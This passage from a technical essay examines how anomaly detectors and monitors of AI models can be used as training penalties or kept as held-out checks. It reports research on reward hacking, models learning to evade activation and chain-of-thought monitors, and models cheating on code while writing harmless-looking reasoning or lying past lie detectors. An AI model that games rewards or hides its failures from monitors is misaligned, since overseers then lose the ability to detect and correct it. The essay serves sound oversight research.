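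During training, the share of the agent's actions that the detector flagged as unfamiliar fell steadily. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's behaviour was moving closer to the record. They may well be right, but the agent was training against the same detector, so the share would also have fallen if the agent had moved towards unfamiliar actions that the detector misses. As in planning, the return in the simulator is more convincing evidence.

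### Penalising outliers in a reward model

In reward hacking, a language model earns high scores during reinforcement learning by exploiting its reward model's mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to discourage and measure reward hacking.

Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a code of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from the code. Its training keeps information that helps predict which of two responses people prefer, while a KL term, like the one in a variational autoencoder, discards much of the rest. To define what is normal, the researchers compute the mean and covariance of the codes for responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. The anomaly score $D(x)$ of a new response is the Mahalanobis distance of its code from that mean.

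GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 sets of prompts, the hacked responses were consistently outliers in InfoRM's codes. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate them well from other responses. Outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacking, so the result depends on how InfoRM forms its codes.

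The penalised reward is

$$r(x) - \gamma D(x)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues justify it with a worst-case argument. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ of the numbers in the code $h$, with codes centred on zero. The preference data determine the weights only roughly, so the true weights $\theta$ lie somewhere in a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$:

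$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta - \hat\theta) \leq B$$

The lowest reward that any weights in this region could give the response is

$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance, up to a constant factor. Subtracting the penalty therefore gives approximately the lowest reward that any reward model that fits the data would assign. An unusual code gets a larger penalty because the data provide less information about how to score it. But this reasoning holds only if the code contains everything people care about. If a bad response has the same code as a good one, they get the same reward and the same penalty.

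### What the penalty gained

Miao and colleagues trained each of four language models with InfoRM, once with the penalty and once without. GPT-4 then compared the two versions' responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version on two sets of prompts, one to test helpfulness and one to test harmlessness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness: with penalty / without | Harmlessness: with penalty / without |
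|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28% / 24% | 39% / 16% |
| Llama3-8B | 26% / 21% | 44% / 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% / 19% | 42% / 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% / 28% | 35% / 20% |

The gains are larger on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone had left some reward hacking, than on the helpfulness prompts, where it had already removed the obvious cases.

The usual way to limit reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the probabilities of individual tokens close to those of the original language model. The distance penalty restricted Llama2-7B's improvement less. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses from the model trained with the distance penalty 57% of the time and those from the model trained with the KL penalty 13% of the time. On the harmlessness prompts, it preferred them 30% and 24% of the time, respectively.

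### Whether the outlier measure still works

The same distance also gauges reward hacking during training. If the codes of normal responses follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. With 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128, and 1% of normal responses exceed about 168. Miao and colleagues call the share of responses beyond such a cutoff the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It should stay near 1% as long as the responses look like those from before reinforcement learning.

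When the researchers trained language models with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. MOP is most useful in this setting because the distance it relies on comes from InfoRM, which played no part in training those language models, so training did not push that distance down. Stopping training when MOP rose produced better responses than either continuing or using the KL penalty. Using MOP to decide when to stop does put some optimization pressure on it, but far less than a penalty applied to every response.

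With the distance penalty, MOP stayed low throughout. Miao and colleagues count this as further confirmation that the penalty prevents reward hacking. It is weak confirmation, because the penalty lowers the very distance that MOP measures. Suppose a reward model could encounter three kinds of response, and $\gamma$ is 0.1:

| Response | Reward | Distance | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.0 | 11 | 1.9 |
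| Hacked, with an unusual code | 4.5 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Hacked, with an ordinary code | 4.0 | 11 | 2.9 |

Without the penalty, training favours the hacked response with the unusual code, and MOP rises. Adding the penalty makes training favour the hacked response with the ordinary code instead, so MOP falls to its normal level although the responses are still hacked. If there were no hacked response with ordinary code, training would favour the good response, and MOP would fall just as far. The fall in MOP therefore can't be used to tell whether the penalty has stopped the hacking or hidden it.

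GPT-4's verdicts were not used in training, so we can use them to distinguish these outcomes. They suggest that the penalty reduced hacking. The penalised models won more comparisons than they lost in all eight pairings in the table, and GPT-4 also identified fewer hacked responses. GPT-4 labelled only three familiar kinds of hacking, so it could have missed a new kind, but one that made responses noticeably worse should still have lowered the win rates.

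This supports using the distance as a penalty more than it supports using it as a detector. Testing whether MOP still detects hacking in a penalised model would require labelling that model's responses without using the distance, then counting how many of the hacked ones lie beyond the cutoff. If few hacked responses remain, the test needs a large sample.

When developers use MOP to set the strength of the penalty, they can also detect a penalty that is too weak but not one that is too strong. Miao and colleagues found that MOP was still elevated when $\gamma$ was below 0.1 and low from 0.1 upwards. A stronger penalty should keep it low even if the responses get worse. Developers can detect both problems with win rates, which were also best at 0.1 in the same tests.

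### Updating the detector during training

A grader can become less reliable during training even if nothing exploits it, because the outputs it judges become less like the ones it learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating part of the reward model at every training step, using the language model's latest internal activations. This improved results on dialogue and summarisation without much extra computation.

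The updates use no new human judgements, however. For each prompt, the method treats the highest-reward response as the better example and the lowest-reward response as the worse. If the reward model ranked the two wrongly, the update can reinforce the mistake. An OOD detector carries the same risk if engineers refit it on data it recently accepted.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that OOD detection on a language model's activations constrained a model trained to evade other monitors. But they doubt it would be enough against a model whose evasion arose naturally.

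Such penalties can still help. Boney and colleagues' robot ran faster with one, and Miao and colleagues' language models gave better answers. In both cases, a measurement that the optimiser could not influence showed the benefit. Once a detector's score has helped to train a system, a low score partly reflects that training and is no longer independent evidence that the system is safe.

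## Keeping the monitor separate from training

A fall in a monitor's alarms is fairly good evidence that a model has improved if the monitor's verdicts have never influenced the model's training. Builders who want this evidence need a monitor that is held out in this way. Keeping it held out takes some organisation, because verdicts can influence training through people, files and software that nobody thinks of as part of the training process.

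### Tracing the paths from score to training

The work starts with a list of every person and program that receives the monitor's output. For each one, engineers ask whether a different score could have led to a different model. Rewards and data filters are the obvious routes, but there are others:

- Checkpoint choice. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the fewest alarms has selected on the score, even if the training algorithm never used it.
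- Prompt edits. People can read, compare and undo changes to a saved prompt, which is an advantage over changes to weights. But Wahi warns that a one-line edit can alter behaviour substantially, so reading the edit is not enough.
- Bug fixes. If engineers repair only the faults in a training environment that the monitor revealed, the model can still learn to exploit the rest.
- Dashboards. A developer who sees the alarm rate next to the accuracy figures every morning will tend to keep whatever changes lower it.
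- Later models. A new model that trains on an older model's outputs can inherit habits that the older one learned under pressure from the monitor.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, raise the problem that bug fixes pose for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They found no evidence of this problem but thought it needed study.

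Training can also affect a monitor's evidence by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview was exposed to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least Anthropic's second such incident. OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released models. In the cases described, no monitor's verdict entered the reward, but monitors read the chain of thought, so rewarding it can change the evidence they use.

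Preventing a leak is much easier than proving afterwards that it did no harm. OpenAI discovered its mistake when it built a system to scan training runs for this problem. It then checked for damage and found no clear effect on how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that these checks could miss a rare effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts and lost reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal, even though this would affect only 15 in every million training attempts. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The review estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something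 of this kind.

Engineers can test whether software lets the monitor's scores affect training by repeating a small training run with the scores replaced by random numbers and every other random choice kept the same. If the resulting model is different, the scores are still affecting training. This test can't detect a developer who sees the scores on a dashboard and changes training in response, so it must be paired with a review of who sees the scores.

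Training can still influence what a monitor measures, even when the monitor is kept entirely out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training on final outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer than it is. It identifies two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Training could conceivably have a similar effect on internal activations, which is one reason to keep testing a monitor even if it has never been used in training.

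### Freezing and versioning

If the model and the monitor change together, nobody can tell which caused a fall in alarms. Engineers should freeze the monitor between planned updates and number each version. The frozen package includes the detector's weights, the code that prepares its inputs, its calibration set and its threshold. If a language model acts as judge, the package also includes its prompt and the software that reads its answers. That software failed when one of Wahi's judges stopped giving scores.

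The definition of a failure also needs to be fixed in advance. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to look for any behaviour a user describes. They fixed each description and its criteria before labelling any examples. Adjusting the criteria after seeing the labels could have made the monitor look better without improving it. They also chose one threshold on validation data and used it for every category in the test.

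A simple check is to store a thousand cases with their scores and rescore them every week. If a score changes while the version number stays the same, part of the package was not frozen.

### Separating data, weights and staff

The cases that test a held-out monitor must stay out of the monitored model's training data, or the model can learn to behave well on those cases in particular. Sharing data also lets one mistake affect both the model and the test of its monitor. In one of Wahi's systems, corrupted labels led the optimiser to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A monitor tested on the same labels would have approved the change.

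The monitor's weights should also be separate from the model's. A detector that shares layers with the monitored model changes whenever training changes those layers, so the held-out monitor should run on its own copy of them. If it has to read the model's activations, it can do so without sending anything back to the model.

Access is harder to arrange because developers need to see failures to fix them. A separate team can run the held-out monitor and normally report only whether a version passed. When the team releases a failing example, it moves that example and its near-copies to the development data and replaces them with new ones.

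The held-out cases have probably leaked into training if the model does clearly better on them than on newly collected cases of the same kind. Access logs and a search for near-duplicates in the training data can help find the leak.

### Choosing a held-out monitor

A copy of the monitor in use is a poor held-out monitor, because anything that evades one evades the other. The held-out monitor should use different inputs and a different method. If the monitor in use measures the reconstruction error of camera images, the held-out one might compare the model's bounding boxes with laser measurements of the road.

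Differences in design do not guarantee different mistakes, so engineers have to measure the overlap on labelled failures. Suppose each monitor misses 100 out of 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same cases. If both miss 60, then

$$P(\text{held-out misses} \mid \text{in-use misses}) = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

The held-out monitor catches 90% of all failures, but only 40% of those that the monitor in use misses. The 40% matters more because optimisation pressure favours failures that the monitor in use misses. Iyengar's graders accepted many of the same wrong answers, which suggests that two monitors often miss many of the same failures when both are language models.

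Even this figure is based on the assumption that training favours all the escaping failures equally. A better but expensive test is to train a spare copy of the model against the monitor in use, then measure how much rarer the bad behaviour has become and how often other monitors detect what is left. If the overlap grows with each model update, the held-out monitor is becoming less useful and needs replacing.

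### Limiting how often anyone consults it

A held-out monitor is useful only if it influences some decision, and its most defensible use is as a pass-or-fail check on a finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend. The test in this example passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and small changes to a misaligned model would be enough for it to pass.

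If developers penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance of an aligned model to stay at about 10%, because training will find those small changes. If they instead train normally, discard any model that fails and start again with another method, the chance for a model that passes is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

The 50% follows from the assumptions, whereas the 10% is a judgement about how training would go.

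A commenter objected that the methods probably succeed or fail together. This affects how often developers can repeat the check. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is easy, so that 20% of methods work, or hard, so that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After ten failures, a model that passes on the eleventh attempt has only about a 19% chance, because so many failures make it more likely that the problem is hard. Developers therefore have to keep a record of attempts with every pass.

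Repeated checks also let developers fit their work to the particular cases in the test. Suppose a bad version has a one-in-a-million chance of passing because the sample happened to suit it. After $k$ yes-or-no results, developers could have arrived at any of up to $2^k$ versions, depending on the answers, so the chance that they end up with a bad version that passes by luck is at most

$$2^k \times 10^{-6}$$

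This limit is 0.1% after ten results, but after twenty the formula no longer rules anything out. If each result is a detailed figure with a thousand possible values, the same happens after two results. If developers receive only a pass or a fail and stop at the first pass, $k$ checks have only $k$ possible endings, so the limit after twenty checks is 20 in a million. Giving developers less detail therefore keeps the test useful for many more checks.

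The reusable holdout is a statistical method for this problem. It compares each result on the developers' own data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the developers' own result. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added, and this can happen only a fixed number of times before the team needs new held-out data. The method protects against luck in the choice of cases, but not against a kind of failure that the monitor always misses.

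MacDermott notes that developers can overfit to a validation set, though this is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. Steady improvement on the held-out test without any improvement on fresh cases is a sign of overfitting to the validation set.

### Planting known cases

If a monitor raises no alarms, the system may be safe, or the monitor may have stopped working. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes to distinguish these cases by mutation testing, in which engineers introduce known faults and count how many the test detects. For example, they might fine-tune a model to flatter its users and then run the usual evaluation on it.

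The count of planted faults detected also affects how to interpret an ordinary result. Suppose an evaluation raises no false alarms and 97% of cases pass. The true fault rate is about 5% if planted faults show that the evaluation detects 60% of faults, and about 3% if they show that it detects 99%.

To test a camera monitor, engineers can insert foggy or frozen frames into recorded video. To test a language model's monitor, they can send known bad outputs through the same software as real ones. The planted cases need to look like ordinary traffic, but they should carry a private label so engineers can remove them before anyone collects the logs for training. On a moving car, the test should run on a copy of the monitor that isn't connected to the brakes.

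Planted faults are often easier to catch than natural ones, as Huang, Cai and colleagues found with their surgical-robot monitor. Old planted cases also show only whether the monitor still catches what it used to, not whether a newly trained model has moved towards failures that the monitor misses. Engineers therefore need new cases from each model version, including failures that people or search programs found by trying to evade the monitor.

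A drop in detection on the old cases points to a broken monitor. If detection stays high while complaints about undetected failures increase, the planted cases are out of date.

### Refitting after a model update

A detector that reads activations depends on one version of the model, because training can shift the activations even if the model's answers barely change. Suppose the scores of normal cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, hazardous cases average 4 with the same spread, and the threshold is 2.33. The monitor then has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 95% of hazards. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by one point.

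| Change in scores | False-alarm rate | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 99.6% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 75% |

Operators would notice the upward shift within hours. The downward shift is more dangerous, because it looks like an improvement.

After each update, engineers should:

1. run the new model on a stored set of normal inputs and record its activations;
2. refit the detector to these activations;
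3. set the threshold from separate calibration inputs;
4. repeat the tests on hazardous and planted cases, and measure the overlap with the held-out monitor again.

The stored inputs must be cases that people have checked, not cases that the old monitor accepted. A detector that reads only the raw input doesn't need refitting if the conditions of use stay the same, but it does need retesting because the new model may fail on different inputs.

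Developers should refit the monitor after training rather than as part of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Nanda expects that if developers train a model against a frozen probe, a new probe will probably work afterwards. But if they retrain the probe every hundred steps and keep training against it, the model may end up with activations in which no such probe can detect the concept.

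### Comparing two alarm rates

Suppose that, after a round of training, the monitor in use flags 1% of outputs, down from 10%, while the held-out monitor still flags 9%. At least 8% of outputs are now flagged only by the held-out monitor. There are three likely explanations: training has hidden failures from the monitor in use, the monitor in use has stopped working properly, or most of the held-out monitor's alarms were false all along.

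Planted cases show whether the monitor in use still works. People can distinguish the other two explanations by labeling 200 of the outputs that only the held-out monitor flagged. If 120 are bad, at least about 4.8% of all outputs are failures that the monitor in use misses. If only 4 are bad, the held-out monitor is mostly raising false alarms, and training may well have worked.

Now suppose that both rates fall to 1%. This is better news, but its strength depends on how far the monitors' misses overlap. Assume that removing the failures and hiding them from the monitor in use were equally likely beforehand, and that removing them would certainly lower both rates. If hidden failures would also escape the held-out monitor 10% of the time, the probability that training removed them is

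$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 91\%$$

If they would escape it 60% of the time, the probability is only 63%. The calculation does not apply if the held-out score was used in training, like the distance that Miao and colleagues used as both a penalty and a gauge.

A fall in the alarm rate can also be too large to be explained by fewer real failures. Suppose the monitor originally flagged 10% of outputs and half of those alarms were false. Removing every real failure would still leave an alarm rate of about 5%. If the rate falls to 1%, most of the false alarms have disappeared too. The model may have learned to avoid whatever sets off the monitor, harmless or not, or the monitor's scores may have shifted.

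### Whether to train on detected failures

Once a monitor has found a real failure, developers have to decide whether to train on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gives the strictest answer. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), he argues that developers should train only on a model's final outputs, and never on what they learn by inspecting how it reached them. People rely on such inspection to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on the findings teaches the model to defeat the inspection. Mowshowitz counts any use of the findings that affects any model as pressure, but concedes that avoiding all such pressure is very hard.

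The argument draws on Baker and colleagues' experiments with models that cheated on programming tasks. When the reward depended partly on a monitor of the model's reasoning, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless.

Nanda replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that experiments should determine whether internal activations are a worse proxy than outputs. Critics answer that developers need the internals as a held-out test. If a model is trained against its internals and they stop showing a problem, the model may have learned to hide the problem there too.

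*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on some monitors and holding others back. The essay cites experiments in which the research group FAR trained language models with a lie detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Strong penalties for moving away from an honest starting model also helped. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to plant hidden flaws in code. The model learned to get past a monitor of either its output or its reasoning, but when it faced both, reasoning no longer helped it. These results suggest that training against strong and varied monitors can sometimes make models more honest, though the results depend on the particular models and tasks.

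A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose that training could produce a sound model with probability $P_A$, a model with a fault that the monitor detects with probability $P_W$, or a model with a fault that it misses with probability $P_S$. Training against the monitor removes the detectable faults. Let the generalisation coefficient $R$ be the factor by which it also changes the ratio of sound models to hidden faults. The probability of a hidden fault is then

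$$\frac{P_S}{P_S + R\,P_A}$$

Because the three original probabilities add up to one, this is no higher than $P_S$ only if

$$R \geq 1 + \frac{P_W}{P_A}$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being sound, a 60% chance of having a detectable fault and a 10% chance of having a hidden one. If training favours neither sound models nor models with hidden faults, $R$ is 1. The chance of a sound model then rises to 75%, but the chance of a hidden fault also rises, to 25%. Keeping the chance of a hidden fault at 10% requires $R = 3$. The more often the monitor finds faults across training runs, the higher the required $R$, because more of those runs could end in a hidden fault.

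Nobody yet knows how to measure $R$ reliably. The condition is also stricter than some developers need, because it accounts only for hidden faults. A 75% chance of a sound model may be worth the extra risk if detectable faults are common and the fallback can't contain them, but there is less to gain if the fallback stops them reliably.

Developers can also respond to an alarm without penalising the model for triggering it. They can close the loophole that made cheating possible, leave the flagged attempt out of training, or write down the principle the model broke and train the model on it. These steps still use the monitor's findings, but they give the model less direct practice in avoiding alarms. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for good behaviour, so in practice developers are choosing which ones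 to keep out of training.

Frequent, minor failures are the best candidates for developers to train against, provided that a held-out monitor can check the result. A sign that the model is deliberately deceiving its developers is a much worse candidate, because hiding that sign would be so harmful. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says developers should probably not deploy such a model.

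### Training with one monitor and testing with others

Two sets of experiments from October 2026 are relevant to this dispute. Both concern monitors that read written reasoning, so they apply to OOD scores only by analogy.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) trained three language models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Each task added something to a prompt, such as a suggested answer or a fictional reason to deceive. The monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether the addition had led the model to a particular target answer. During reinforcement learning, one frozen language model judged separately whether the final answer matched the target and whether the reasoning openly gave the addition as a reason for it. The model being trained earned 4 points if both were true, lost 2 if only one was, and got nothing if neither was.

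The researchers then tested the models on different tasks with three other language models as monitors. Simply counting detections would be misleading, because a model might have given the target answer without the addition. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of the target answer with and without it, $R_c = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, and $T$ the share of target answers that the monitor flags when the addition is present. The detection rate $r_c$ for answers that the addition really caused then satisfies

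$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{T + R_c - 1}{R_c}\right) \leq r_c \leq \min\left(1,\; \frac{T}{R_c}\right)$$

With $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $T = 0.6$, the rate is between 47% and 80%. Each score in the table is the lower limit multiplied by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged. The table gives the scores out of 100, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Monitor: Qwen3-32B | Monitor: Llama3.3-70B | Monitor: GPT-OSS-120B |
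|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 → 70.4 | 56.0 → 58.9 | 69.4 → 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.3 → 65.1 | 55.2 → 61.3 | 68.3 → 68.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.0 → 52.1 | 39.9 → 45.7 | 36.6 → 61.6 |

All nine scores rose, so the models had not merely learned to score well on the monitor used to train them. Some gains were negligible, and scores fell on some individual tasks. Two other training methods, which did not use a monitor's output as a reward, raised the score in 17 of 18 comparisons.

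This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that penalising alarms is safe. The model earned reward for revealing its reasons, whereas a penalty for alarms gives it an incentive to hide them. The model also earned reward for going along with the added pressure, even when that meant deceiving, since ignoring the pressure earned nothing. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. All the monitors were language models reading the same kind of text, so they may miss the same things.

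Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a model that had already learned to evade a monitor. It wrote programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, and its reasoning concealed this. The researchers then trained it without using any monitor's verdicts. For each prompt $x$, they sampled several pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, and rewarded reasoning that made its own output easier to predict:

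$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{m_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an output, $|o_i|$ is the output's length, and $m_i$ is the output's average probability over all the sampled pieces of reasoning, including its own. If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others, $m_i$ is 0.3 and the logarithm is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If all four probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. Another penalty discouraged the model from changing what it would do after a given piece of reasoning, and so from inventing a private code.

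A frozen monitor detected 1.4% of the cheating programs before this training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the further penalty, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, since the monitor detected only 3.9% of the cheating programs from a model rewarded for length alone. Training can therefore restore some of the evidence that earlier training hid, while keeping a monitor held out. But the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the cheating programs, so it is safer to prevent training from hiding the evidence than to rely on restoring it later.
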